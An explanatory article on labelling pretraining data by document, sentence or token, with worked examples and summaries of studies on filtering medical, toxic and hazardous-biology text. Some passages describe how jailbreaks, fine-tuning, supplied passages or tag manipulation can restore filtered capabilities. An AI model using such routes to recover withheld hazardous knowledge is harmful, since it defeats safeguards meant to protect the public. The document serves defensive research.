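# Labelling training data by document, sentence or token: what each unit wastes and what it misses

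## Labels, units and the ways to act on them

A concept label records whether a piece of training text expresses a given concept, such as toxicity, medicine or hazardous biology. Developers of large language models use these labels mainly in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous collection of web pages, books and papers (the corpus). They remove the text labelled as expressing the concept, put a tag in front of it, or leave it in place but stop the model from learning to write it.

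The unit of labelling is the piece of text that receives one label. It can be a document, a segment of a document, a sentence or a single token, which is the word or word fragment that a language model processes as one item. A concept seldom takes up a whole document, so a developer who labels whole documents will also act on a good deal of text that doesn't involve the concept. Labelling by token means getting far more labels right.

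### One document, four treatments

Here is a short travel article:

> The ferry to the island leaves the old harbour at nine. In spring the crossing takes four hours and can be rough. If you get seasick, take a tablet an hour before boarding. Sip some water and lie down until it passes. The upper deck has the best view of the cliffs. Buy the return ticket early on the quay.

The third and fourth sentences give medical advice. Medicine is a convenient stand-in for hazardous subjects. Rathi and Radford (2026) chose it for *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* because they lacked the resources to train models large enough to show dangerous capabilities. If each word counts as one token (real tokenizers also split words and count punctuation), the article has 60 tokens, and 20 of them are medical.

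Suppose a developer wants to act on the medical content. Dropping the document removes all 60 tokens, including those about the sailing times and the cliffs. Tagging keeps every word. The developer inserts a control token meaning "medical" before each of the two medical sentences, and perhaps another meaning "other" before each of the remaining four, and the model learns which kind of sentence follows each tag.

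Loss masking also leaves the article unchanged. The model still gets all six sentences as input, but it isn't trained to predict the 20 medical words. It is still trained to predict "The upper deck has the best view" from a context that includes the text about seasickness. Token removal replaces each medical word with a placeholder, so the model's input is two sentences about a ferry, 20 placeholders, and two more sentences about a ferry.

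### What each treatment does to the loss

A language model trains by next-token prediction. It takes the tokens so far and gives a probability to every token that could come next. The loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that really came next: about 0.69 if that probability was one half, about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. Training adjusts the model to lower the total over the text,

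L = Σᵢ −log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

where xᵢ is the i-th token.

Each token appears in this sum in two ways. The word "tablet" has its own term, in which the model tries to predict it, and it is also part of the condition in every later term. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining*, call these the target role and the context role. They write the loss with two separate streams of text, a context c that the model reads and a target y that it must predict:

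L = Σᵢ −log p(yᵢ | c₁, …, cᵢ₋₁).

In ordinary training, the context c and the target y are both the original text. An intervention changes one or both of these streams, or switches off some of the loss terms. Loss masking sets mᵢ = 1 for each labelled token and 0 for the others, then multiplies term i by (1 − mᵢ). Token removal does the same and also writes the placeholder into c. Tagging adds tokens to c, which changes the context the model predicts each word from. Usually the tags are added to y as well, so the model also learns to predict them. Dropping the document switches off all its terms, and the model trains on other text instead.

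| Treatment | What the model reads | Word losses that count | Clean words lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 words | 60 | 0 |
| Document dropped | nothing | 0 | 40 |
| Sentences tagged | 60 words and the tags | 60 | 0 |
| Loss masked | 60 words | 40 | 0 |
| Tokens removed | 40 words, 20 placeholders | 40 | 0 |

Masking and removal look alike in the last two columns, but Rathi and Radford point to a trade-off between them. Masking keeps the surrounding text coherent, but the model may build useful internal representations of the masked words because they help it predict what follows. Removal prevents this but leaves the text full of gaps.

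Yuan and colleagues found some evidence that the choice of role can matter more than the accuracy of the labels. They replaced about a tenth of the training tokens with plausible wrong words, picked by a language model, and recorded their exact positions. Masking the loss at those positions repaired none of the damage to the model's predictions on clean text, while keeping every loss and marking the same positions in the input repaired about 40% of it. These were single wrong words scattered through ordinary prose, so the result is weak evidence about passages on a forbidden subject. But a developer whose correct labels have no effect should at least check whether the intervention acted on the right role.

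Harsher changes to the loss train the model against the labelled text. Unlikelihood training replaces the usual term with −log(1 − p), which grows as the model gives the unwanted token a higher probability p. Gradient ascent reverses the sign of the usual loss. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filter medical documents out of a corpus and then, every 50 training steps, take one step of gradient ascent on some of the documents they removed.

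### Three choices behind "token-level"

Developers may use "token-level" to describe any of three separate choices: the unit that gets the label, the unit that the intervention acts on, or how finely the labelling model analyses the text.

The unit labelled can be larger or smaller than the unit acted on. In *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) score the toxicity of each sentence, give every token its sentence's label, and then change the loss on individual tokens. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, an early study of sentence tagging, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) average sentence scores to decide which documents to drop.

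Acting on a unit larger than the one labelled requires a rule for combining the labels, and a bad rule can do as much harm as labelling errors. One rule is to average the labels. Two of the six sentences in the ferry article are medical, so the average is one third, and a filter with a threshold of one half keeps the article and all of its medical advice. The opposite rule drops a document if any token in it is labelled. If a labeller wrongly flags one clean token in a thousand, at random, a clean document of 1,000 tokens has a probability of only 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, of being kept. The filter would therefore drop nearly two thirds of such documents.

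Something close to this happened in an experiment by Tyagi, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026), in *Surprise Masking*. They fine-tuned a model (trained an already finished model further) on 11,250 synthetic coding conversations, 10,000 of which contained a planted private value such as an account number. Their labeller flagged spans of text to which a public reference model gave low probability. From one fixed set of flagged tokens they then tried several actions:

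| Action on the same flagged tokens | Private values recovered | Coding tasks solved within five tries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.3% | 60.6% |
| Mask their loss | 2.3% | 66.9% |
| Drop every conversation that contains one | 2.0% | 28.0% |

Both actions protected the private values about equally well, but the second severely damaged coding performance. It left only 293 conversations. About 1,250 had no planted value, so it must have removed more than 950 clean conversations because something in them was falsely flagged. The size of the drop in coding performance is less certain because it comes from a single training run, whose schedule repeated the 293 conversations about 77 times, while the other runs made two passes over the full set.

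How much text the labeller reads is a separate choice from both units. "Sip some water and lie down until it passes" could come from a yoga class, and only the sentence before it shows that it is a remedy for seasickness. A labeller that reads one sentence at a time may well let it through. Rathi and Radford give the example of "virus", which belongs to medicine or to computer security depending on the surrounding text. Their labeller reads the text on both sides of each token before giving that token its own label. In the coding experiment, Tyagi and colleagues score windows of four tokens, but the reference model computes each probability from all the preceding text, back to the start of the example.

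### Precision and recall, counted in tokens

Precision and recall measure how good a set of labels is. Precision is the share of flagged tokens that carry the concept; the other flagged tokens are clean text that is wasted. Recall is the share of concept-bearing tokens that the labeller flagged; the other concept-bearing tokens are harmful text that the labeller missed.

| What the labeller flags in the ferry article | Precision | Recall |
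|---|---|---|
| The whole document | 33% | 100% |
| Both medical sentences | 100% | 100% |
| Only the sentence with the tablet | 100% | 55% |
| Only "seasick" and "tablet" | 100% | 10% |

The last row shows why token labels need to cover phrases as well as keywords. Rathi and Radford want their labeller to flag all of "insert the catheter", because the whole phrase gives the instruction.

Precision and recall depend on the unit being counted. If a document counts as medical whenever it contains medical advice, dropping the ferry article scores 100% on both, even though two thirds of the discarded text was about a ferry. For the same reason, scores from labellers with different units are not comparable. Rathi and Radford report an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.941 for their document labeller and 0.894 for their token labeller, yet the token labeller made the better filter.

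Some authors report waste against a different total. Tyagi and colleagues use "target coverage" for recall, but their "collateral masking rate" is the share of all clean tokens that the labeller flags. When the concept is rare, this rate can be low even though precision is also low. In a corpus of a billion tokens of which 1% are medical, a labeller with 90% recall and a collateral rate of 1% flags 9 million medical tokens and 9.9 million clean ones. Its precision is under 48%, which sounds poor, but the developer loses only 1% of the clean text. Anyone comparing two methods should check which figure each paper uses.

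The harm a false positive does also depends on the action. Wrongly masking a token removes one chance for the model to learn to predict it, whereas wrongly penalising a token teaches the model to avoid ordinary language. For example, Wang and colleagues could apply plain loss masking to both "possibly toxic" and "definitely toxic" sentences, but unlikelihood training on the "possibly toxic" ones slightly degraded the model, so they used it only on sentences that scored above 0.99. Glarou and Jaggi likewise use two cut-offs on one ranking of documents. They remove the most medical documents until a fifth of the corpus is gone, but apply gradient ascent only to documents from the top 5%.

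Neither fraction measures how much a model learns from a given token. Rathi and Radford concede that their labeller finds tokens related to medical knowledge, which are only a proxy for the tokens that make a model better at medicine.

### Keeping a capability out, or keeping it under control

Some developers want the model to lack the capability entirely. Rathi and Radford argue that once a capability exists in a pretrained model it is extremely hard to remove, and that jailbreaks (prompts that get round safety training) or a little fine-tuning can bring it out again. The appropriate test is therefore how much work an adversary must do to recover it. Glarou and Jaggi fine-tune each model on medical papers and count the tokens it needs to match the loss of a model trained on the unfiltered corpus. At about a billion parameters, a model trained with document filtering alone needed 0.10 million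 tokens, and one that also had gradient ascent needed 2.09 million, about twenty times as many. Both figures are tiny compared with the roughly 20 billion tokens of pretraining, so the absence of a capability is a matter of degree, at least at this size.

Other developers want the model to have the knowledge, but they want to control when it appears in the output. A content moderator, for example, needs a model that recognises abuse but does not produce it. Wang and colleagues built their method for this purpose. In one experiment, they fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model on profiles of fictitious authors and masked the loss on the authors' names. The model then gave a name in 4.1% of its answers, compared with 34.3% after ordinary fine-tuning. It still learned most of the knowledge, answering 20.8% of the questions fully correctly, compared with 28.2% after ordinary fine-tuning and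 3.5% before any fine-tuning.

Tags also serve this second aim, but they have a known weakness. Wang and colleagues object that a model trained with tags still learns to write the unwanted text, so anyone who holds the weights can manipulate the tag to get it. The model may also produce such text without an attack. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) used synthetic documents to teach a model to associate unsafe behaviour with a newly invented token. Some of that behaviour returned without the token when prompts merely resembled the later training prompts. This set-up differs from tagging web text, so the result only raises the possibility that tags could fail in the same way.

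The best unit and action depend on the developer's aim. In the ferry article, a developer who wants a model with no medical capability can cut the two sentences as finely as the labels allow, since the removed words don't need to stay readable. Loss masking is a doubtful choice for that developer because the model still reads the advice. A developer building a moderator wants the model to read the advice, so replacing it with placeholders would defeat the purpose. A tag has to describe text that the model will go on to write, so it suits a sentence or a document better than a single word.

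Rathi and Radford admit that filtering dual-use knowledge is hard to get right when the main concern is what the model does for its users. For models whose weights stay private, they suggest releasing a filtered version to the public and a fully capable one to trusted users.

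## Measuring how a concept is spread through a corpus

A third of the ferry article was medical, but other documents in a real corpus may be medical throughout, mention a tablet once, or contain no medicine. How much each labelling unit wastes and misses depends on this mix. A developer can measure the mix before training a model by labelling a random sample of documents as finely as possible, then plotting a histogram of the share of each document that carries the concept.

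If nearly all the documents are at the two ends of the histogram, the whole document is a good unit to label. Dropping the documents at the harmful end loses little clean text, and keeping those at the other end lets little harmful text through. Documents in the middle are harder to filter, because keeping or dropping the whole document is wrong for part of its text.

### Two sums

Suppose document i has nᵢ tokens and a share hᵢ of them carries the concept. The h is for "harmful", though the concept may be as innocent as seasickness. For any document filter,

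wasted clean text W = Σ nᵢ(1 − hᵢ), summed over the dropped documents,

missed harmful text M = Σ nᵢhᵢ, summed over the kept documents.

The ferry article contributes W = 40 and M = 0 if it is dropped, and W = 0 and M = 20 if it is kept. If H is the total amount of harmful text in the sample, recall is 1 − M/H and precision is (H − M)/(H − M + W).

The same sums give a limit on how well any document filter can do. For a fixed number of dropped tokens, dropping the documents with the highest hᵢ first removes the most harmful text, and so minimizes both W and M (give or take the last document, which may not fit exactly). A better document classifier can approach this limit but not pass it. If filtering at this limit still wastes too much text, the developer needs a smaller unit.

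A plain histogram counts every document once, while W and M count tokens, so the bars should be weighted by document length. The labelled data used to train a classifier is also unsuitable as the sample. Rathi and Radford trained theirs on equal numbers of medical and non-medical tokens, drawn mostly from academic papers, which is sensible for training but can't be used to estimate how common medicine is on the web.

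Rare concepts need large samples. If one document in 1,000 carries the concept, a random sample of 1,000 documents has a 37% chance of containing none, and a sample of 3,000 still has a 5% chance. A keyword search can find extra examples, which the developer then weights down to their true frequency. But the developer must still draw part of the sample at random from the documents the search did not return, because otherwise the estimate leaves out text that expresses the concept without the keywords.

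### The counts for medicine

Rathi and Radford plotted this histogram for medicine in FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. About 23% of the documents had no medical tokens, about 40% had some but no more than 10%, and 37% were more than 10% medical. Their document classifier flagged 18% of the documents, but only half of the tokens in those were medical, so removing them would discard one non-medical token for every medical one.

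The counts also show that at least 19% of all documents were more than 10% medical but not flagged by the classifier, even if every document it did flag was above that threshold.

These figures rest on noisy token labels. The histogram uses labels from a small classifier, while the "half" figure uses labels based on a larger model's internal features. The small classifier was trained to imitate those labels, but disagrees with them on about 11% of tokens.

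The 23% figure for documents with no medical tokens is the most sensitive to labelling errors, because a single false flag removes a document from that group. One random false flag per 1,000 clean tokens, as in the earlier example, would remove most clean documents of 1,000 tokens, so the true share of documents without medicine could be well above 23%. The share of documents above 10% is less sensitive, because random errors at that rate rarely put 100 false flags in one document. Systematic errors can still change it, since a labeller that mistakes biochemistry for medicine will push whole chemistry pages above 10%.

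A developer who knows the error rates can partly correct for them. If the labeller flags a share r of the harmful tokens and a share f of the clean ones, the flagged share of the text will on average be

o = r·h + f·(1 − h), so that h = (o − f)/(r − f).

With r = 90% and f = 2%, an observed share of 10% corresponds to a true share of about 9.1%, but an observed share of 3% corresponds to only 1.1%, because low observed shares are mostly error. The correction works for averages over many documents, and only if the error rates are similar throughout the corpus.

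These percentages can't be assumed to hold for another project. Rathi and Radford count virology and human physiology as medicine but leave out psychiatry, public health and childcare, and a different boundary would give a different histogram. They also chose educational pages because models trained on the ordinary web version of the collection did poorly on medical tests. An ordinary crawl probably contains less medicine.

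### The sums for a thousand documents

Suppose a corpus has 1,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each. As in the counts above, the document filter drops 180 documents, and half of their tokens are medical. It removes 90,000 medical tokens and wastes 90,000 clean ones. The counts don't give the average medical share of the other 820 documents, but if it is 4%, the filter misses 32,800 medical tokens.

For comparison, assume a token labeller with 90% precision and 90% recall, roughly as good as the one Rathi and Radford built. It would find 110,520 of the sample's 122,800 medical tokens, miss the other 12,280, and flag 12,280 clean tokens.

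| Unit dropped or masked | Medical tokens caught | Medical tokens missed | Clean tokens wasted | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document | 90,000 | 32,800 | 90,000 | 50% | 73% |
| Token (assumed labeller) | 110,520 | 12,280 | 12,280 | 90% | 90% |

The estimate of the document filter's recall depends on the assumption that the 820 kept documents are 4% medical on average. If the counts are right, at least 190 of them are more than 10% medical. Those 190 alone hold over 19,000 medical tokens, so the average can't be below about 2.3%. Recall would be 83% at that average and 58% at 8%. Precision is 50% in every case because it depends only on the removed documents, so a developer who inspects only those won't notice the difference in recall.

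The average isn't enough to work out the trade-off in raising the document filter's recall. To match the token labeller's 90% recall, the filter must catch another 20,520 medical tokens from the 820 documents.

If each of those documents is 4% medical, it holds 40 medical tokens. The filter then has to drop 513 more documents, and the total waste rises from 90,000 clean tokens to about 582,000, more than half of the sample. If instead 190 of the documents are 15% medical and the rest hardly medical at all, with the same average of 4%, dropping 137 of the 190 is enough. The total waste is then about 206,000 clean tokens, which is still 17 times what the token labeller wastes. Because the average is the same in both cases, a developer can only tell which one to expect from the histogram.

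Published miss rates for document filters often leave out this scattered text. Glarou and Jaggi found that at the threshold with the best F1 score, 15% of medical documents would stay in their corpus. This figure is a share of documents and excludes medical sentences in documents that nobody would call medical, so M/H could be well above 15%.

### Flagging a unit for a single match

False flags alone can ruin the rule that flags a unit if any token in it matches, as the earlier example showed. The rule also does badly on long units when every label is right. If a feature occurs on a share q of tokens, placed independently of one another, a unit of n tokens escapes only when all n tokens lack it. The rule therefore flags a share 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ of the units. For a feature on 0.5% of tokens:

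| Unit | Units flagged | Share of the flagged text that has the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Single token | 0.5% | 100% |
| Sentence of 20 tokens | 9.5% | 5.2% |
| Segment of 128 tokens | 47% | 1.1% |
| Document of 1,000 tokens | 99% | 0.5% |

Recall is perfect in every row, but by the last one the rule is flagging nearly the whole corpus.

Uses of a word cluster in the same documents, for some words more than others. In *Inverse Document Frequency (IDF)*, Church and Gale counted words in 85,432 Associated Press stories from 1989. "Boycott" occurred 1,009 times. If those uses had been placed independently, they would have appeared in about 1,003 stories, but they appeared in only 676, since a story about a boycott tends to use the word more than once. "Somewhat", which can turn up in a story about anything, occurred 1,013 times and appeared in 979 stories, close to the 1,007 expected.

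In *Empirical Estimates of Adaptation*, Church measured the same tendency by splitting each story in half. In the agency's 1990 stories, the word "hostages" appeared in about 1.5% of second halves overall, but in 56% of those whose first half contained it. For "except", which is about as common, the figure rose only from 1.6% to 4.9%.

The any-match rule flags less clean text when the feature is tied to a topic. Church and Gale got a much better fit from a model by Slava Katz, in which most documents have no chance of containing the word and the rest contain it at varying rates. In a cruder version, the same 0.5% of tokens all fall in a tenth of the documents, where they make up 5% of the text. The rule then flags 10% of documents rather than 99%, and 10% of segments rather than 47%. Even so, 95% of the text in the flagged documents is clean.

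The labeller's random mistakes don't cluster with the topic. With one false flag per 1,000 clean tokens, the flagged share of documents rises from 10% back to 67%, and the flagged share of segments rises to 21%. Long units did badly in the original calculation even though it had no false flags. With labels that contain random mistakes, they do badly even when the concept is concentrated in a few documents.

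Builders of web corpora have addressed this problem with lists of obscene words. C4, a widely used corpus, has an optional filter that rejects any page containing a listed word. *From Data to Device* (Gold, Schwirjow and colleagues, 2026) replaced this with a ratio for a German model, dropping a document only if more than 0.5% of its words were profane, to spare documents with isolated profanities. In a text of under 200 words, a single listed word exceeds 0.5%, so the ratio still rejects short pages for one word. It also passes a 10,000-word text with 50 listed words, even if they are all in one paragraph.

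The final pipeline in *FLUX* (Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues, 2026) removed bad lines, a smaller unit than the document, and did not use C4's word list. It kept 27.2 billion tokens, compared with 23.4 billion for a version whose document filters included the word list. A small model trained on the larger set also scored slightly better on a group of benchmarks, 45.45 against 44.24.

This result is only suggestive, because they changed several filters at once, tested their own pipeline, and were trying to remove noise such as menus and boilerplate rather than harmful text. In an intermediate version, they added line cleaning but kept the document filters, and the yield fell to 21.0 billion tokens. Line cleaning therefore saves text only if it replaces the document filters.

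### Concepts with a location, and concepts without one

All of this arithmetic is valid only if hᵢ exists, meaning that someone could mark the tokens in a document that carry the concept. A concept is located if its tokens can be marked this way, and diffuse if they can't. Names, slurs and most single facts are located. For example, the advice to take a tablet an hour before boarding begins and ends at particular words.

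A concept can be easy to locate in a text and still be spread thinly across a corpus. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2, an early language model trained on English documents, learned some basic French from short quotations in those documents. Anyone could mark where each quotation began and ended, but a filter that judged whole documents by language would have kept the French because the documents were mostly English.

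Researchers have collected the most direct evidence on toxicity, because several groups have asked people to mark the toxic words. *UTNLP at SemEval-2021 Task 5* (2021) describes 8,629 English comments, of which 8,101 have at least one marked span. The spans average 2.29 words, though the longest has 176. *MUTEX* (2026) reports a similar pattern in Urdu posts. Most have one continuous toxic span that covers less than 30% of the tokens, and only about 12% have several separate spans. But those posts average seven to nine tokens, so 30% is only two or three words. Data like this can show that toxicity in a short post is usually located in particular words, but not how it is distributed over a long article.

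The English set also has 528 comments, about 6%, with no marked span. *Cross-Domain Toxic Spans Detection* (2023) suggests that the annotators may have disagreed about which words to mark, so that none won a majority, or may have agreed that the comment was toxic without any particular words being responsible. In a second set, of posts from Twitter and Gab, only 1.8% have no marked span. The annotators there had to highlight the words that justified their verdict, which may have led them to mark something even when the toxicity came from the post as a whole.

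People also disagree about where the toxicity is. For *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025), annotators marked either individual words or the entire sentence, which suggests that some toxicity can't be located in particular words. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), was 0.55 on spans and 0.56 on whether the text was toxic at all. Some of the error in hᵢ therefore comes from human disagreement, which a better labelling model won't remove.

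*ToxiREX* (2026) describes the harder cases. A person can plainly assert something offensive without using a toxic word, or state one thing and imply another. Many posts also make sense only as part of a conversation. "They would, wouldn't they?" might be banter or contempt, depending on the post it answers, so even careful labelling of those four words alone can't determine which it is. Rathi and Radford draw a related contrast between toxicity and medicine. If toxic text is removed from a model's training data, the words it uses will still appear there in other contexts, whereas much medical vocabulary seldom appears outside medicine.

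Other concepts, such as stance, may have no location even in principle. A local paper could report every late ferry and never mention the punctual ones, in sentences that are all accurate and polite. The bias is in what the paper left out, so there is no token to label. Deception across a narrative is similar. If a character says in the first chapter that he was at home all evening, and only the ninth chapter reveals that he lied, nothing in the first chapter's sentence distinguishes it from a true one.

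A third kind of harm comes from combining harmless sentences. One sentence says that a woman is the only vet in her village, another names the village, and a third says that the vet lives next to the church. Together they reveal her address. Labelling one sentence at a time gives no reason to flag any of them. If the sentences came from three different documents, document labels would miss the harm too.

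One test that helps tell these cases apart is to delete the marked span from each sampled document and ask a second reader whether the remaining text still expresses the concept. The ferry article is no longer medical without its third and fourth sentences, so its medical content was there. The one-sided report stays one-sided whichever sentence is deleted. The test can't single out a harmful sentence in the case of the vet's address, because deleting any one of the three sentences protects her. Two careful annotators could therefore mark different sentences and both be right.

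If a concept is diffuse, token shares are not very informative. The one-sided report expresses the stance as a whole or not at all, so its token share hᵢ can only be 0 or 1. Dropping it then wastes nothing by definition, which removes the case for token labels. Many concepts, like toxicity, will be diffuse in some documents and confined to particular spans in others. For these the developer should label the sample twice, once by document and once by span, and count the documents that express the concept but have no marked span. A token filter would miss all of these documents even if it reproduced the span labels perfectly.

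## Dropping whole documents

A document filter gives each document a single label, which is the most one can expect when a concept is diffuse. The main practical difficulty is the number of documents to label. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) wanted to train models that knew little about hazardous biology, and their web corpus alone had 410 million documents, or about 500 billion tokens. Running a large language model over all of it would have taken too much compute, so they ran a less demanding test on every document and sent only those that failed to a better one.

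### Screening, classifying and replacing

O'Brien and colleagues screened documents with a word list, a search that takes little compute and runs on ordinary processors. To build the list, they had a language model pick out technical terms from 15,231 papers on hazardous biology. They kept the 6,178 terms that had at least 40% of their uses in those papers rather than in papers on general biology. Documents with two or more of these terms went on to the next step, and the rest, including about 92% of the web documents, stayed in the corpus. Gold and colleagues similarly ordered the filters for their German corpus so that the early ones, which needed little compute, discarded as much text as possible.

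The classifier runs only on documents that the screen flags, so the pipeline's recall can't be higher than the screen's. If a screen catches 98% of the harmful documents and the classifier catches 90% of those, the pipeline catches 88%. O'Brien and colleagues measured a recall of 98% for their word list, but the true figure for the web is probably lower. The hazardous documents in their test set were scientific papers, rewritten versions of those papers, and web documents that the list had already flagged, so the test excluded web pages that the list missed because they described the same biology in everyday words.

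For the second step, they fine-tuned ModernBERT-Large, a small language model, to estimate the probability that each document was hazardous. Its training set had about 198,000 documents, including papers that experts had sorted into hazardous and general biology. To help the classifier handle more than academic prose, the team added copies rewritten as lectures, exams and articles, as well as web pages labelled by a larger model. Running both steps on the whole corpus added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

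ModernBERT can process up to 8,192 tokens at a time. For a longer document, the developer has to cut the text into segments, score each one and combine the scores.

The next choice is the threshold, the probability of being harmful above which a document is dropped. O'Brien and colleagues set theirs at 0.0105, or about 1%, because they preferred wasting clean text to missing harmful text. The final stage of training used 50 billion tokens of selected text, with a high proportion of science. This threshold removed about 5% of the documents in that stage, and a threshold of 0.5 removed about 2%.

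Finally, the developer has to replace the removed text. Otherwise the filtered model will train on less text than the unfiltered one, and the comparison will be unfair. They can start from a larger pool and filter it down to the intended size. But if the filter removes mostly science and the replacements are ordinary web pages, the model will also learn less of the science that is harmless. When O'Brien and colleagues used the classifier in the final stage, they filled the gaps with documents that the word list had flagged but the classifier had then approved, which kept the share of scientific text about the same.

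### Turning segment scores into one decision

A document's score can be the maximum of its segment scores, their mean, or the share of segments above some cut-off. Suppose a classifier scores three documents for medical content, each split into ten segments of 500 tokens. The first is a travel guide with one segment of medical advice, the second is a sports newsletter with a line or two of medical advice in every segment, and the third is a first-aid manual.

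| Document | Segment scores | Maximum | Mean | Share above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel guide | one 0.95, nine 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.14 | 10% |
| Sports newsletter | ten 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0% |
| First-aid manual | ten 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 100% |

With a threshold of 0.5, the maximum rule drops the travel guide and wastes 4,500 clean tokens to catch 500 medical ones. The mean rule keeps the guide and misses those 500. Lowering the mean rule's threshold to 0.3 catches the newsletter but not the guide, because the guide's nine clean segments lower its mean score. A share rule that drops documents with at least 20% of their segments flagged also keeps the guide. It keeps a newsletter of any length too, because none of the newsletter's segments scores high enough to be flagged.

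Like any rule that acts on a single match, the maximum rule is also more likely to drop long documents by mistake. If the classifier wrongly flags 1% of clean segments at random, the rule drops 9.6% of clean documents with ten segments and 39% of those with fifty. The share rule drops a clean document of ten segments only if at least two are wrongly flagged, which happens 0.4% of the time. An unusual topic can mislead the classifier throughout a document, so real errors tend to occur together and the gap between the rules will be smaller in practice. However, the share rule allows more harmful text in longer documents. A book of 100 segments can contain 19 harmful ones and still pass.

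O'Brien and colleagues used the maximum rule, which fits their preference for waste over misses. But the rule can't have affected many documents. Those in the final training stage averaged about 560 tokens, so at most 7% could have filled the classifier's window. The classifier gave nearly all the others a single score based on the whole document.

### Two tests on hazardous knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, on 500 billion tokens of web text and then the 50 billion selected tokens. They tried the word list alone, dropping every document it flagged, and the list followed by the classifier. The list alone removed 8.42% of the web documents and 9.36% of the selected ones. Adding the classifier in the final stage reduced the share of selected documents removed to 4.96%.

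To measure hazardous knowledge, they used the biology part of WMDP, a public multiple-choice test of facts that are related to dangerous subjects but fairly harmless themselves. Three other language models could answer 405 of its questions from the options alone, so the team left those out of the multiple-choice score. They also ran a version that hides the four options from the model and counts the one it gives the highest probability as its answer. Guessing scores 25% on both versions.

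| Filter on web text | Filter in final stage | Hazardous biology, options shown | Hazardous biology, options hidden | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| List | List | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| List | List and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| List and classifier | List and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |
| List and classifier | List | 36.8% | 25.2% | 56.2% |

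All four filtered models scored close to chance when the answer options were hidden, but lost only about a third to a half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing when the options were shown. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that models learn general tricks for multiple-choice questions, which would explain some of the remaining lead.

Some filtered models have higher general averages, probably because of noise. Nearly all of the gain from 56.1% to 57.9% comes from LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, where the score rose from 47.1% to 54.1%. Elsewhere in the same paper, the unfiltered model scores 51.9% on that test.

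The word list may have removed useful text. The two models whose final-stage data was filtered with the list alone lost about 1.7 points on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, while the two that also used the classifier in that stage lost 0.1 and 1.0. The list removed nearly twice as many documents as the classifier in the final stage, with no clear further reduction in hazardous knowledge. With only one model per row, these differences are suggestive at best.

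The team then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning each model for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of hazardous biology papers. The filtered models resisted relearning it for far longer than models protected by circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal activity on hazardous topics. Even fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text soon undid circuit breaking, but it left the filtered models' scores unchanged.

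This seems to conflict with Glarou and Jaggi's result, in which a document-filtered model needed only 0.10 million tokens of medical papers to catch up with an unfiltered one, probably because the two teams measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi counted tokens until the filtered model predicted medical text as well as the unfiltered one did, and a model may make most of that improvement by learning the vocabulary and style of medical papers. O'Brien and colleagues tested particular facts, which probably take many more examples to learn. The experiments also used models of different sizes and filtered different subjects, so this explanation is likely but not certain.

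O'Brien and colleagues concede that 300 million tokens is not many, and that an attacker who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can probably run thousands. They expect attackers to have more trouble getting good data, since WMDP's creators spent over $200,000 on their datasets and tests. Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information in the prompt. When the team put a passage containing the answer before the question, the filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages together.

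In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic, an AI developer, ran a similar test on a wider subject, trying to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They compared several kinds of classifier on synthetic documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large model given written rules about what counts as harmful, had the best F1 score, 0.96. A much smaller model fine-tuned on labelled examples came second with 0.94. Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so they used the small model and tried adding Sonnet as a second step.

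The second step made the filter worse, even though it raised the F1 score. The resulting model did slightly better on the harmful questions than a model trained with no filtering at all. Chen and colleagues think this may be because the synthetic documents, which a language model wrote as answers to exam questions, differ from real pretraining documents.

They also tried a simple density score, the number of harmful names in a document relative to its length, which works like a share rule for words. Combining it with the small classifier did not consistently improve results, so they used only the classifier.

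To choose a threshold, Chen and colleagues pretrained models on data filtered at several settings and plotted harmful knowledge against useful abilities. Overly aggressive filtering did the most damage to harmless chemistry and biology. At a threshold of 0.939, accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss on general knowledge, science, prose, code or mathematics. They describe this as a 33% relative reduction because accuracy above random guessing fell from 8.7 points to 5.8. Each score has a margin of 0.4 points, so the reduction could be between about 25% and 41%.

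On the same scale, the filters in *Deep Ignorance* cut the lead by 35% to 50% with the answer options shown, and by at least 84% with them hidden. The comparison is rough because the questions, models and corpora differ. The unfiltered Anthropic model also had little relevant knowledge, which makes any reduction harder to measure.

### Clean pages lost, planted comments kept

The optional word filter in C4, which rejects a page for a single listed word, is an old example of what such a rule can waste. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared the corpus with and without it. The filter cut documents by 7.6%, from 395 million to 365 million, but cut tokens by 21%, from 198 billion to 156 billion. The rejected pages therefore averaged about 1,400 tokens and the others about 430, so the document count alone badly understates the loss.

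Some of the 42 billion lost tokens were obscene, so the figure is an upper limit on the waste. Dodge and colleagues found that the filter disproportionately removed text in African American English and text about LGBTQ+ identities. Precision measured over the whole corpus can miss this kind of error, because a filter can be right about most pages and still remove much of what one group writes.

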